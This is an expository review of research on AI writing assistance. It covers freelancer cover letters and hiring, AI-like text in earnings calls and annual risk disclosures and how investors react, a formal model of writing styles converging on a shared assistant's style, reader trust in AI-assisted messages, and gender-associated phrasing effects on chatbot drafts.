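In the model, each worker has an ability $a$ and a cost $c$ of doing the job, and chooses a price $b$ and an effort $e$. The cost of effort is $e^2/(2\exp(a))$, so it is lower for more able workers. Workers increase their effort until a little more would cost as much as it brings in:

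$$\frac{\partial P}{\partial e}\,(b - c) = \frac{e}{\exp(a)}$$

Here $P$ is the worker's chance of getting the job. The researchers estimated $P$ from actual hiring decisions and $c$ from the prices workers chose, then solved for $a$. If a worker put a lot of effort into a letter that could bring only a small gain, they inferred that effort came easily to that worker and counted this as high ability.

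According to the estimates, employers would pay $52 more for a worker whose ability was one standard deviation higher. The correlation between letter scores and ability was 0.55. Country, reputation and how soon a worker found the job post explained only about 3% of the variation in ability, so employers had little besides the letters by which to judge it.

The researchers then simulated the same market with no signal, so workers competed only on price and on the characteristics employers could see. The table shows how much more or less often employers hired each group.

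| | All workers in the group | Lowest-cost fifth | Highest-cost fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most able fifth | −19% | −15% | −24% |
| Least able fifth | +14% | +14% | +39% |

Able workers lose partly because they tend to have higher costs, perhaps because they have better alternatives, so they struggle to compete on price when letters no longer set them apart. The average winning price falls by 5%, from $108 to $103, and workers' total gains from the market fall by 4%, even though they no longer spend effort on letters. Employers gain slightly (less than 1%), because lower prices more than make up for hiring less able workers.

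The model's weakest point is that it infers ability from effort on the letter, so a worker who is desperate for the job or enjoys writing may look more able than they are. This measure has some support, since workers with higher estimated ability were more likely to finish jobs with five-star ratings. The model also implies that over a quarter of workers would have paid to be hired. The researchers attribute this to leaving out the value of early jobs for building a reputation.

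### Comparing the simulation with the observed market

Both studies found that employers gave much less weight to tailored letters after AI tools arrived, although the studies measured tailoring differently and covered partly different jobs. Galdin and Silbert found that the value of a high tailoring score began to fall soon after ChatGPT's release and fell further after the Bid Writer's launch. This supports the suspicion that Cui and colleagues missed part of the decline.

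Their results on reputation also agree. In the real market, reputation became a better predictor of callbacks. In the simulation, employers hired workers with high reputations 2% more often and newcomers 7% less often.

By contrast, the shift from more able to less able workers comes from a simulation, and neither study observed it directly. The simulation also removes the signal completely, while employers in 2024 still valued a letter one standard deviation better at $15. The estimated losses for able workers are therefore better read as what could happen if letters lost all their value than as what had happened by 2024.

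The results for total hiring are easy to reconcile, since Cui and colleagues saw no discernible change and the simulation predicts a fall of only 1.5%, which would be hard to notice in weekly figures. The wage results are harder to reconcile. The simulation predicts 5% lower winning prices, while Cui and colleagues found them stable in the five months after the launch. In Galdin and Silbert's data, winning prices fell by about 5% between the two periods, but the number of applications per job also doubled, which could have lowered prices by itself.

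Completion rates hardly changed in either study, although one might expect more failed projects if employers were hiring less able workers. But AI models that write cover letters can also write code, and they may have helped less able workers finish jobs they could not have done before.

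## Earnings calls and annual reports

On Freelancer.com, employers gave less weight to tailored cover letters once an AI tool could write them. Investors might do the same with companies' reports and speeches, because they also use these to judge something they cannot see directly, such as how well a business is doing. Corporate writing also leaves a much better record than most workplace writing, because listed companies in the United States publish an annual report, called a 10-K, and data firms sell transcripts of their earnings calls.

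An earnings call is a conference call, usually held every quarter, in which a company's executives read out prepared remarks about its results and then take questions from financial analysts. Researchers can therefore compare scripted and live language from the same people in a single call. *Linguistic Passiveness in Earnings Calls and Stock Returns* (2026) uses only the question-and-answer part of US calls, because the answers are largely unscripted and closer to how managers naturally talk.

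If companies write earnings-call scripts with AI but executives have not picked up the model's style in their own speech, the scripts should become more alike while the executives' answers to questions stay as varied as before.

### Scripts and live answers

*The Penalty of AI-assisted Disclosure*, by Jujun Huang of Binghamton University and colleagues, compares prepared presentations with live answers in a large sample of earnings call transcripts. Ammann (2026), in *Will AI make corporate communication sound the same?*, reports that they found strong similarities across companies' presentations, while the live answers tended to be distinct. Huang attributes the difference to AI mostly influencing language that people can prepare and polish.

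Ammann's article, which the university published, gives no sample size, similarity measure, effect size or baseline for how alike the presentations were before ChatGPT. Some of the similarity surely predates ChatGPT, because scripts typically include a legal warning about forecasts and then go through revenue, costs and the outlook, while answers depend on what the analysts ask. The relevant measure is therefore how much more the scripts converged than the answers did (the difference-in-differences).

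If similarity between companies rose from 0.70 to 0.76 for scripts and from 0.50 to 0.51 for answers, the gap between scripts and answers would grow by only 0.05, from 0.20 to 0.25.

In the Georgia Tech doctoral dissertation *The Influence of AI-Like Text on Responses To Disclosure*, Irons (2025) used two commercial AI-detection programs to compare earnings calls from before and after the release of GPT-4 in early 2023. AI-like text became significantly more common in prepared remarks but not in answers. It appeared more often at smaller and younger companies. It was more positive than other text, expressed less uncertainty and contained more statements about the future.

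Huang and colleagues studied how similar companies' language was to one another's, while Irons studied how often it resembled an AI model's. If both results hold, they are consistent with scripts converging on the model's style, although neither study shows this by itself.

Some evidence of AI use does not depend on detectors. *AI Is Reshaping Financial Reporting and How Company Leadership is Catching Up* (Slack-Jorgensen, 2025) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that ON Semiconductor and Hewlett Packard Enterprise use AI for first drafts of their quarterly and annual filings. *Barron's* counted uses of "It's not just a ___, it's a ___", a phrase ChatGPT is known for, in press releases, filings and call transcripts. The count doubled twice in a row from 2024, according to The Decoder's *Corporate America's favorite ChatGPT phrase doubled twice since 2024*.

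Company disclosures may have contained too little AI text by 2024 to make companies in general sound much more alike. CommPRO's *How Disclosure Language Influences Retail Investor Attention* puts the share at up to 4.5% of new disclosure text that year. If a model had written 4.5% of scripts in full and people had written the rest, both scripts would be AI-written in only 0.2% of pairs of scripts, and just one would be in another 8.6%. Spreading the same amount of AI text over every script would not change the average similarity much either. The true share could be higher, because detectors can miss text that people edited after a model drafted it. In a 2025 survey that CommPRO cites, nearly 60% of investor-relations staff said they used AI in their work.

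### What the live answers can show

Like other unscripted speech, live answers on earnings calls could help distinguish a style that speakers have learned from text that a tool supplied. If the scripts changed and the answers did not, the change probably came from the tool, although the comparison is less straightforward than it seems.

The main problem with comparing executives' scripts to their answers is that executives often do not write the scripts. Investor-relations staff draft many of them, and lawyers check the wording. If the staff had learned to write like a model, the scripts would become more alike even when nobody used AI, and the executives' answers would not show the change.

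Analysts' questions also keep the answers varied. If one chief executive has to explain a delayed factory and another a lost contract, their answers will differ even if both have picked up the same phrases. A measure that mostly reflects subject matter could easily miss a change in wording like the rise of "delve" in recorded speech.

Detectors may miss a model's influence on spoken answers in earnings calls. False starts and unfinished sentences could lead a program to classify the answers as human even if the speaker's vocabulary had moved towards the model's. Some answers are also less spontaneous than they sound, because executives rehearse for likely questions and their staff can use a model to draft the replies.

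A more sensitive test would track how often individual executives use the words that models overuse when they answer a question that comes up on almost every call, such as one about next quarter's profit margins. If executives with AI-like scripts started using these words more than other executives over time, they probably learned them from the scripts or from using AI themselves. If not, there would be a stronger case that the convergence comes from the tool.

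### Risk sections and what detectors flag

Annual reports cover the same topics every year, so their wording can be compared over time. Giulia Redigolo of the business school Esade and Niccolò Marcarini of the Catholic University in Milan analysed more than 5 million sentences from the sections where US companies list the risks they face. Esade's *When AI writes risk* reports that the number of sentences classed as AI-generated rose by 38% after ChatGPT's release. Sections with more of these sentences were shorter and easier to read, but also more standardised, more repetitive from year to year and less specific to the company.

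The detector also flags text written without AI. The 38% increase means that for every 100 sentences it flagged before the release, when very few companies could have been drafting reports with a language model, it flagged 138 afterwards. If companies kept producing the earlier kind of sentence at the same rate, such sentences would make up about 72% of what the detector flagged after the release. Many of them are probably boilerplate, meaning standard text that a company can reuse with few changes. A risk section with a high AI score may therefore just contain a lot of boilerplate, which would also make it repetitive and unspecific.

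False positives matter most when real AI use is rare. *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026) ran the detector Pangram on 32,516 analysts' reports from 2023 and 2024 and found AI text in 105 (0.3%). Pangram classed 29 of the 105 as fully AI-generated or AI-assisted and 33 as mostly human. If it wrongly flagged only one in a thousand human-written reports, about 33 of the 105 would be mistakes.

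A steady error rate cannot by itself explain a rise over time, because the errors before and after cancel out. Detector errors are therefore unlikely to explain the increase Irons found in scripts, unless human-written scripts also became more formulaic for other reasons. Studies of market reactions are more vulnerable to these errors, because they depend on which documents the detector flags. If it flags dull documents, researchers will find that investors react weakly to "AI" text even if no AI was involved.

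### Boilerplate before ChatGPT

Corporate reports had a reputation for sameness long before 2022. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) cites 2017 research showing that 10-K reports were growing longer and more redundant. *Bloated Disclosures* (2023) used a GPT model to summarise earnings calls and management's discussion and analysis, the section of an annual report where executives explain the results. The documents date from 2009 to 2020, and the summaries were often more than 70% shorter than the originals. Where the model could cut more text, share prices reflected information less efficiently, and some investors seemed to know more than others.

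Boilerplate was already associated with poorer markets before AI could have written it. AI may also change the kind of boilerplate. Earlier complaints were about length, but the AI-heavy risk sections were shorter, yet more standardised.

Companies also imitate each other. Hassani, Bahini and Mushtaq (2025), in *Discourse vs emissions*, found widespread similarity in how 828 listed US companies write about climate change, and took it as a sign of imitation. Lawyers and investor-relations staff have good reason to reuse wording that a regulator has already reviewed without objecting.

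Companies' calls and reports can also become more similar because they cover the same new topic, such as AI itself. *Corporate responses to generative AI* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that managers talked about generative AI far more after ChatGPT's release. According to Mirova's summary of the paper, the share of calls that mentioned it rose from 0.34% in the third quarter of 2022 to 9.25% soon afterwards. *Earnings calls citing 'AI' surge in 2025 as 'uncertainty' mentions fade* (Estrada, 2025) reported that "AI" was the most-used term in S&P 500 companies' earnings calls by late 2025. Annual reports have also added passages about the risks of AI, and *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) found that many of these are generic. Two risk sections could therefore become more alike because both companies added a vague paragraph about AI, even if neither used AI to write it.

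Live answers on earnings calls help a little to separate the effect of AI writing tools from the effect of companies discussing the same topic. Analysts also ask about AI, so the shared topic should make both the answers and the scripts more alike. But executives choose what goes into a script, while analysts steer the answers, so a fashionable topic could still affect the scripts more.

Some companies also write their reports to suit the software that reads them. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Risks of Algorithm-Written MD&As* (2025) describes a study in which ChatGPT and Gemini scored 80 MD&A sections on how well they suited machine readers. The sections came from 20 large companies between 2021 and 2024, and the scores rose steadily over that period. Using clear headings and consistent terms for machine readers would make reports more uniform, whether people or AI wrote them. But language models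 may score AI-written text more highly.

### How investors reacted

Huang and colleagues found that companies with more convergent language had more negative initial market reactions. According to Ammann, they attribute this to investors taking such language for boilerplate and assuming it contains little new information about the company. Irons found in a dissertation that share returns were more strongly linked to the tone of ordinary text than to that of AI-like text, which suggests that AI-like text may mute investors' response.

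*More Than Human*, a study presented at Peking University, reached a much more favourable conclusion. It used language models to detect AI-generated text in earnings calls from 2015 to 2024. Companies with more AI text had larger stock market responses to their earnings releases and more accurate analyst forecasts. They also had narrower bid–ask spreads, the gaps between the prices at which traders will buy and sell a share. These gaps tend to shrink when traders worry less that others are better informed.

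*Generative AI for Analysts* (2025) studied analysts' reports after the data company FactSet launched an AI platform called Mercury. Reports that cited FactSet became richer than other reports, with 27% more text sources, for example, but they led to 21% less abnormal trading.

| Study | Text | What went with more AI text or more similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Earnings calls | More negative initial reactions |
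| Irons | Earnings calls | Weaker link between tone and returns |
| *More Than Human* | Earnings calls | Larger responses to earnings, narrower spreads, smaller forecast errors |
| Redigolo and Marcarini | Risk sections | Weaker and slower price reactions, less trading |
| *Generative AI for Analysts* | Analysts' reports | Less abnormal trading, less accurate forecasts |

Some of these findings look contradictory but are not. A reaction can be both larger and more negative. Let $E$ be how far a company's earnings beat expectations, $A$ the amount of AI text and $R$ the percentage change in its share price:

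$$R = \beta E + \gamma A + \delta A E$$

With invented values of $\beta = 1$, $\gamma = -0.5$ and $\delta = 0.5$, good news of $E = 2$ raises the price by 2% if the company used no AI text and by 2.5% if it did ($A = 1$). Equally bad news ($E = -2$) lowers the price by 2% without AI text and by 3.5% with it. The price reacts more strongly to earnings when the company uses AI text, as in *More Than Human*, but the average reaction is more negative, as in the study by Huang and colleagues.

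*More Than Human* and the dissertation by Irons are harder to reconcile, because both cover earnings calls but draw opposite conclusions about how informative AI text is. However, one measures the response to earnings and the other the response to tone. Both found that AI text is unusually positive, so investors may have learned to ignore the tone and pay more attention to the numbers, which would explain both results. The weaker link with tone could also be due to measurement. If only a small part of a call is AI-like, the tone score for that part is based on fewer words, and the extra noise will weaken any correlation.

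*More Than Human* conflicts most clearly with the research on risk sections, since prices reacted more strongly in the former and more weakly in the latter. The type of document may explain the difference. An earnings call is about fresh results, and better wording can make them easier to understand. Brochet, Naranjo and Yu found, according to Rice Business, that calls were harder to follow when they came from countries whose language is very different from English, and that investors traded less in response. AI editing could help such companies. *More Than Human* also found larger benefits when the chief executive's own style was unclear or inconsistent in tone. A risk section, by contrast, is valuable for the details that set one company apart, and a model can remove them.

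### Did AI cause the reactions?

Companies choose whether to use AI, so these links may reflect what kind of company uses it. For example, a company with nothing new to report may fill its script with generic language, and investors would then be reacting to the lack of news. *More Than Human* addresses this with instrumental variables, a method that relies on something that affects AI use but influences investors in no other way, and concludes that the benefits are causal. This is the strongest attempt to establish causation among the studies of company disclosure, but such an instrument is hard to find because whatever leads a company to adopt AI may also change how it communicates. The sample also starts seven years before ChatGPT, so some of the text counted as AI-written may be well-edited human prose. Detectors could be picking up good writing in calls and boilerplate in annual reports,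 which would partly explain the study's largely favourable results and the unfavourable ones for risk sections.

An experiment with live answers shows how AI-like text could be linked to weak investor reactions even when AI didn't draft it. Slides from Northeastern University (2024) describe a test of whether ChatGPT can identify new information in executives' answers, given what they had already said on the call. According to caalley, a website for Indian accountants, share prices moved when a chief executive's answer differed from ChatGPT's and hardly moved when the two were alike. An answer that a model can predict contains little new information, whoever wrote it, and AI-like text in a script or a risk section may leave investors unmoved for the same reason.

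Weak reactions also do not necessarily mean more boilerplate. *Generative AI for Analysts* found that reports using FactSet after the launch of its AI platform, Mercury, were no more repetitive and no harder to read, yet people traded less on them. The study did not measure whether different analysts' reports became more alike. Their forecasts also became less accurate, by 0.157 standard deviations relative to other analysts. The loss was concentrated among analysts short of time, such as those covering many companies. When the researchers gave the information from the reports to a machine-learning model, its forecasts did not get worse. They conclude that the platform supplied more information than busy analysts could process.

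Investors have also started using AI to read disclosures, and Bertomeu argues in *Voluntary Disclosure, Misinformation, and AI Information Processing* that this can lead companies to disclose less. In this theory, AI sometimes makes things up, so investors find it harder to tell that a company is withholding bad news. If companies started withholding more after 2022, investors would react less strongly to their reports even if the style had stayed the same.

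Researchers can separate style from substance by changing the wording of a call while keeping the figures the same. *Corporate Earnings Calls and Analyst Beliefs* (2025) did this with a language model, varying features such as jargon and the emphasis on risk, and then used another model to predict how analysts would respond. These features accounted for about 25 to 35% of what the full text could explain. The analysts were simulated. A similar experiment with real investors could compare a company's own script with an AI-polished version containing the same facts.

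A simpler check with the existing data would be whether risk sections from 2019 to 2021 that the detector flagged also drew weak reactions. If they did, boilerplate would explain most of the later result. If the link appeared only after ChatGPT's release, AI would be a more convincing cause.

The effect may also depend on the reader. Redigolo and Marcarini found that small private investors traded more when risk sections contained more AI text, but found no clear decline in how efficiently prices reflected information. Esade suggests that professionals can make up for a vague report with other sources, while less experienced investors may take it at face value. Crowdfunding on Kickstarter, where members of the public fund new products, offers some support for this. According to caalley, proposals that showed signs of AI writing were more likely to get funding and raised more money, but their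 creators were less likely to deliver on time.

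## What is gained and lost when people write alike

A worker who adopts an assistant's style usually benefits, because the text becomes clearer or more polished. Some of the harm falls on other people, such as careful job applicants whose letters no longer stand out. Thejaswi and colleagues' mathematical model of this trade-off describes when a shared assistant makes people write alike, and why each person may rely on it more than is good for the group.

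### Two writers and an assistant

Each writer $i$ in the model has a preferred style $r_i$, which never changes, and a current style $p_i$. The assistant has a style $q$. In every round, the writer's current style moves part of the way towards a mix of the preferred style and the assistant's:

$$p_i^{t+1} = (1-\alpha_i)\,p_i^t + \alpha_i\bigl[(1-\lambda_i)\,r_i + \lambda_i\,q\bigr]$$

The weight on the assistant, $\lambda_i$, measures how much the writer conforms. The other parameter, $\alpha_i$, sets how quickly the writer adapts but does not affect their final style.

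Suppose style has only two features, blunt requests and softened ones. Writer A prefers to be blunt 90% of the time, or (0.9, 0.1), and writer B prefers the reverse, (0.1, 0.9). The assistant uses both equally, (0.5, 0.5), and both writers have $\lambda = 0.5$. A then settles at (0.7, 0.3) and B at (0.3, 0.7). If $\alpha$ is 0.2, A's share of blunt requests falls from 0.90 to 0.86 in the first round and reaches about 0.72 after ten.

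The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two writers falls by more than three quarters, from 0.53 to 0.12 bits, although the gap between their shares of blunt requests only halves, from 0.8 to 0.4. For fairly similar styles, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the gap, so the same change looks larger as a percentage fall in divergence than as a percentage fall in the gap.

A remains blunter than B however long they use the assistant. Two writers with different preferences become identical under a fixed assistant only if they give their own preferences no weight ($\lambda = 1$), or if different values of $\lambda$ happen to bring them to the same point. The model therefore predicts that convergence will usually level off before writers become identical, but it cannot predict where, because Thejaswi and colleagues did not estimate $\lambda$ from real writing.

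### Fixed, retrained and personalised assistants

In the example the assistant never changes, but in a second version of the model the developer keeps retraining it on text its users have written. If everyone conforms equally, retraining changes which style the writers share but not how far apart they are. For example, if the assistant starts at (0.8, 0.2) and stays there, A settles at (0.85, 0.15) and B at (0.45, 0.55). With retraining, the assistant drifts to the users' average, (0.5, 0.5), and the writers settle at (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7), so the gap between them is 0.4 in both cases.

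The result changes if some people conform more than others. If A has $\lambda = 0.8$ and B has $\lambda = 0.2$, the gap between them is again 0.40 with an assistant fixed at (0.5, 0.5). With retraining, the gap shrinks to 0.26 and the assistant settles at (0.26, 0.74), much closer to B's preference. A's text mostly repeats the assistant's own style and adds little new to the training data, so the people who conform least have the most influence on the style the assistant passes on to everyone else.

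In the third version, each writer has a personal assistant. A share $\rho$ of its new training text comes from that writer and the rest from all users. If everyone has the same $\lambda$, the gap between writers is $1/(1-\rho\lambda)$ times as large as with a shared assistant. The table uses the original example, with $\lambda = 0.5$ for both writers.

| Assistant | A settles at | B settles at | Divergence (bits) |
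|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at (0.5, 0.5) | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.3, 0.7) | 0.12 |
| Retrained on both writers' text | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.3, 0.7) | 0.12 |
| Personalised, $\rho = 2/3$ | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.2, 0.8) | 0.28 |
| Personalised, $\rho = 1$ | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.53 |

If a writer's preferences never change, a fully personalised assistant eventually copies their preferred style and stops pulling them away from it. But if the writer came to like softened requests after months of reading them, the assistant would learn the new preference and the writer would not return to their original style.

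Thejaswi and colleagues also ran simulations, which used no real text or people. They gave 100 simulated writers random styles across ten abstract features, with random values of $\lambda$ and $\alpha$. The average divergence fell by about two thirds with a retrained shared assistant, by just under half with personalised assistants at $\rho = 2/3$, and hardly at all at $\rho = 1$. The drop with a fixed assistant was between those for the retrained and personalised assistants, though the researchers warn that the order of fixed and retrained depends on the settings. Diversity also dipped below its final level in the first few rounds and then partly recovered. If real writers behaved like this, a short trial would exaggerate the lasting loss.

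### Why writers may conform too much

So far $\lambda$ has been a given. Thejaswi and colleagues next let each writer choose it, using a fixed assistant. If writer $i$ settles at style $a_i$ in a group of $n$, their payoff is

$$U_i = -\frac{b}{2}\lVert a_i - q\rVert^2 - \frac{c}{2}\lVert a_i - r_i\rVert^2 + \frac{\theta}{2(n-1)}\sum_{j\neq i}\lVert a_i - a_j\rVert^2$$

Here $b$ is the reward for writing like the assistant, which might arise because readers find the text polished. $c$ is the loss from departing from one's own preferred style, and $\theta$ is the value of standing out from other writers.

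When A moves towards the assistant, A also moves closer to B, so B stands out less, and A has no reason to take that loss into account. With $b = 6$, $c = 4$ and $\theta = 1$, both writers in the example choose $\lambda = 1/2$, although both would be better off if they both chose $1/3$. Neither would keep to $1/3$, because each would prefer 0.48 if the other chose $1/3$.

Thejaswi and colleagues define the price of monoculture as the diversity at the level of conformity that is best for the group, divided by the diversity at the level people choose. In the example, the gap is 0.40 at the chosen level and would be 0.53 at the best one. They measure diversity by squared distance, so the price is $(0.53/0.40)^2$, or about 1.8.

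Their main theorem covers larger groups whose quirks are unrelated to one another. If everyone has the same $b$, $c$ and $\theta$, each writer chooses

$$\lambda = \frac{b-\theta}{b-\theta+c}$$

as long as $b$ is greater than $\theta$. The best level for the group has $2\theta$ in place of $\theta$, because it also counts what each writer's distinctiveness is worth to the others. If $b$ lies between $\theta$ and $2\theta$, everyone conforms to some extent although the group would be best off if nobody did. The price has no upper limit across all possible cases, and it can become very large when people care much more about standing out than about keeping their own style.

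The result assumes, among other things, that standing out has value. If it has none ($\theta = 0$), the writers choose exactly what is best for the group, which Thejaswi and colleagues call beneficial standardisation. This case may be close to the truth in customer support, where customers seemed no worse off when agents wrote more alike, but it describes job applications poorly.

Another assumption is that writers' quirks are unrelated, or at least don't differ from the assistant's style in the same way. Suppose two colleagues are both blunter than the assistant. If the less blunt one softens, the two become easier to tell apart, which benefits the other colleague.

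The model also includes only the writers' payoffs. Thejaswi and colleagues point out that readers may value variety too, and conclude that the loss is larger than they estimate. But readers also value clarity. If a clear email saves ten colleagues a minute each and its author gets little credit, people may conform too little. Whether the model's conclusion holds in a workplace therefore depends largely on what readers gain and lose.

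### The case for a common style

People who favour AI help with workplace writing mostly point to clarity and fewer mistakes. HR Dive reports that professionals surveyed by the business communication researchers Peter Cardon and Anthony Coman generally agreed that the tools' main advantage is removing grammar and editing errors that damage a manager's credibility. One respondent said that some people lack the skill to write an efficient message themselves. In an earlier study by the same researchers, described in the University of Florida's *Should you use AI to write work emails*, almost 900 professionals assessed AI-generated business messages and found them professional, effective, confident and direct.

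The largest experiment on how AI help changes readers' impressions of writers concerns political opinions, not work. For *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 1,501 British adults write paragraphs on political proposals. An AI model wrote another version from each person's rating, bullet points or full paragraph, and the person could edit it. Another 10,017 people rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved.

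On scales from 0 to 100, the AI-assisted paragraphs scored 9.5 points higher for clarity and 23.4 points higher for informativeness. Weaker writers gained the most. People at the 10th percentile for how confident their own writing sounded seemed 18.3 points more confident with AI, while those at the 90th percentile gained only 2.6.

The odds that readers took the writer for a native English speaker were about four times as high with AI. This supports the argument that AI assistants make things fairer for non-native speakers, whose colleagues may mistake unidiomatic English for poor thinking. Röttger and colleagues note that earlier researchers have described such effects as good for equality, but they also warn that unequal access to AI could worsen existing inequalities.

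### The case against

Critics object that the common style is not neutral. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025), a review of research on language and thought, argues that models favour likely next words and so use fewer rare expressions. Since the training text overrepresents some groups, the result leans towards the norms of English-speaking, wealthy populations. Sourati and colleagues accept that AI can make communication more efficient and friendlier, but fear that it also hides signs of culture, region, emotion and identity. They expect a feedback loop in which people absorb the models' style and pass it on in their own writing.

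The experiment by Röttger and colleagues supports part of this argument. AI also made writers seem better educated and richer, and slightly more likely to be white. It made readers' ratings of different writers more alike on 22 of 29 qualities. This adds to the evidence that polishing removes clues to who wrote a text, although the readers here were people, not programs.

The same change can therefore be fairer to an individual writer but harm a group. A non-native speaker who writes like a native speaker may be taken more seriously. But if most non-native speakers do this, their colleagues will rarely see other kinds of English at work and may become less tolerant of them. Those who still write in their own way would then be worse off because of everyone else's choice, much as in the model by Thejaswi and colleagues.

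Writers in the political experiment were quite willing to give up some of their voice. They edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs and preferred the AI version to their own in 63% of cases. The AI made their opinions seem more extreme, even though most of them disliked the idea of it doing so. In a follow-up with 669 writers, Röttger and colleagues warned some of them about such effects, but the warnings did not reliably change how often people edited the text or preferred it. People seem to accept the side effects in return for better prose.

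Developers may have little reason to stop AI drafts from exaggerating writers' opinions. In another follow-up, the researchers generated several drafts and used trained models to pick the one closest to the writer's own stance. This cut the exaggeration by about half. But the selected drafts made writers seem less confident and clear than the usual AI drafts did, and the share of people who preferred the AI version fell from 59% to 49%.

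### When readers know that AI helped

In many experiments on trust, researchers tell readers that the sender used AI. In one of these, Cardon and Coman's *Professionalism and Trustworthiness in AI-Assisted Workplace Writing* (2025), 1,100 professionals assessed congratulatory messages written with low, medium or high levels of AI help. According to the University of Florida's *Is writing with AI at work undermining your credibility?*, 83% considered a supervisor sincere when the supervisor had used little AI, compared with 40 to 52% when the supervisor had relied on it heavily. The share who found the message professional fell from 95% to between 69 and 73%.

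People judged themselves more leniently, rating their own use of AI about the same whether it was light or heavy. The university's article also says employees can often detect AI-generated text. The experiment cannot show this because, according to USC Marshall, the researchers highlighted the AI-written passages for participants.

When readers know that AI helped write a message, it may tell them less about the sender. Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, tested this in two studies with 399 people. Participants read a message from a fictional acquaintance, and some saw a label saying that AI had helped write parts of it. In the first study, they rated how likely a warm person and a cold person would be to write that way. The label made an apology weaker evidence of warmth and a message blaming the reader weaker evidence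 of coldness.

Participants in the second study directly rated how warm the sender seemed. The label lowered ratings for thanks and apologies but not for bragging and blame. A general dislike of AI would have lowered all four, so the result suggests that AI help hurts the sender most in messages meant mainly to show that they care. Colleagues probably don't read a meeting reminder for signs of character, and Coman and Cardon's study likewise suggests that AI is fine for reminders and factual announcements.

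However, the penalty may not come entirely from lost information. *LLM or Human?* (2026) summarises 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which disclosing AI use consistently lowered trust, because people saw it as less legitimate. Trust fell less among people with a positive view of AI.

### When nobody tells them

Colleagues often don't disclose that they used AI. *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026) quotes one person who doesn't usually tell people about using it for emails and another who would be ashamed to admit using it. Experiments that don't tell readers whether AI was used are therefore closer to everyday email, and they find little or no penalty for using it.

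Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, showed 647 Americans personal and workplace emails. Those who knew that AI had written the email formed a much worse impression of the sender than those who knew a person had. But people who received no information about AI judged the sender almost exactly as if a person had written the email. Zhu and Molnar say that reminding participants that AI might have been involved did not make them properly sceptical either. They call this ignorance striking because 46% of participants had used AI to write messages in the previous two weeks.

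The participants may have been less naive than that. If readers give a known human writer 6 points and a known AI user 4, they should give an unknown sender $6(1-p) + 4p$, where $p$ is the chance that AI wrote the email. At $p = 0.46$ the score is 5.1. But $p$ should be the share of messages that AI wrote, and 46% is the share of people who had used AI for messages at all. If AI wrote 10% of messages, the score would be 5.8, and a study with about 160 people per condition could easily fail to detect the difference between 5.8 and 6.

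In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026) had 214 LinkedIn users rate posts from before 2020, some of which an AI model had revised. AI revision changed trust by only 0.016 points on a five-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.093 to 0.125.

Participants were then asked whether a person had written each post without AI, and they were right 49% of the time. Joos and colleagues conclude that readers cannot reliably detect AI revision. But their counts suggest that readers have some ability, since participants labelled 43% of the revised posts as AI-assisted and only 22% of the human ones (48 of 214). Overall accuracy was low because three quarters of the posts were revised and people tended to assume a human author. Asking the model not to sound like AI did not help, as participants spotted 45%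 of those posts, compared with 39% of those revised after a plain request to refine the text.

In the political experiment, unlabelled AI help increased trust. Röttger and colleagues gave 802 readers 20 pence per round and let them send any part of it to the writer of a paragraph. They told readers that the amount sent would triple and that the writer could return some of it. Readers sent 1.6 pence more to writers with AI help. The increase was 2.5 pence when AI had greatly changed how the writer came across and 0.6 pence when it had made little difference. This may explain why Joos and colleagues found no effect, because their original texts were professionals' posts, which probably needed less improvement.

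Repeated exposure at work could change these reactions. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026) reports a survey of about 990 people. Nearly 19% complained that colleagues who send unreviewed AI text leave the reader to check it, and 76 respondents saw stock formatting and phrasing as a sign that nobody had checked. One wrote that they couldn't trust text to be correct if they could tell it was "slop".

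When people write alike, readers who come to connect certain phrases with carelessness also lose trust in a colleague who uses them after checking every fact. In the model by Thejaswi and colleagues, this loss of trust would lower $b$, the reward for writing like the assistant, and people would conform less. The model treats $b$ as constant, so it leaves out this possible limit on convergence.

### When the assistant treats writers differently

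The two-writer example assumes that both writers get the same suggestions, but chatbots also respond to how people phrase a request. In *It's How You Ask* (2026), Van Koevering and Field of Johns Hopkins University tested whether this puts women at a disadvantage. They had GPT-4 rewrite each of 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters in two ways.

One version added features that earlier research found more often in women's language, such as "maybe", "isn't it?", "we" and "lovely". The other was more direct and used "I". For example, one request was "Let's compose an email together to arrange our mid-year appraisal with our team" in the first version and "Compose an email to schedule a Mid-year review with your team" in the second.

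The researchers gave both versions to four older models: GPT-4, Gemma 2, Mistral 7B and a small Llama model. The woman-associated requests generally led to replies with simpler words that were easier to read, most clearly in emails and job applications. GPT-4's replies to these requests were also less formal, on a score that rises as nouns become more common relative to verbs.

| Document | Woman-associated request | Man-associated request |
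|---|---|---|
| Emails | 60.2 | 63.1 |
| Job applications | 66.0 | 67.7 |
| Resignation letters | 59.7 | 61.0 |

The paper's text calls all three differences statistically significant, but its table shows that the difference for resignation letters is not (p = 0.24, with only 27 pairs). Politeness did not differ for any type of document.

The models responded to the writer's phrasing rather than apparent gender, since adding a typical man's or woman's name as the sign-off had virtually no effect. A writer of either gender would therefore get the less formal email by hedging and avoid it by writing bluntly. Van Koevering suggests in *AI tools may make women sound less sophisticated at work* (Dunham, 2026) that British spelling or slang might also change the replies.

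Van Koevering and Field argue that the models are not just mirroring the request, because its style explained at most 34% of the variation in the replies and under 4% of the variation in the formality of emails. But mirroring could still explain why the emails differed in formality by 3 points when the requests differed by 15. The emails would only have to pick up a fifth of the difference in the requests, even if other things caused most of the variation between emails.

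The effect is probably smaller in everyday use. Human raters gave the woman-associated requests 3.35 out of 5 for realism, compared with 4.33 for the man-associated ones, so the rewriting seems to have exaggerated the style. A request to write something "together" can also lead the chatbot to put a friendly remark before the draft. If the measurements included such remarks, the reply would look less formal even when the email itself was not.

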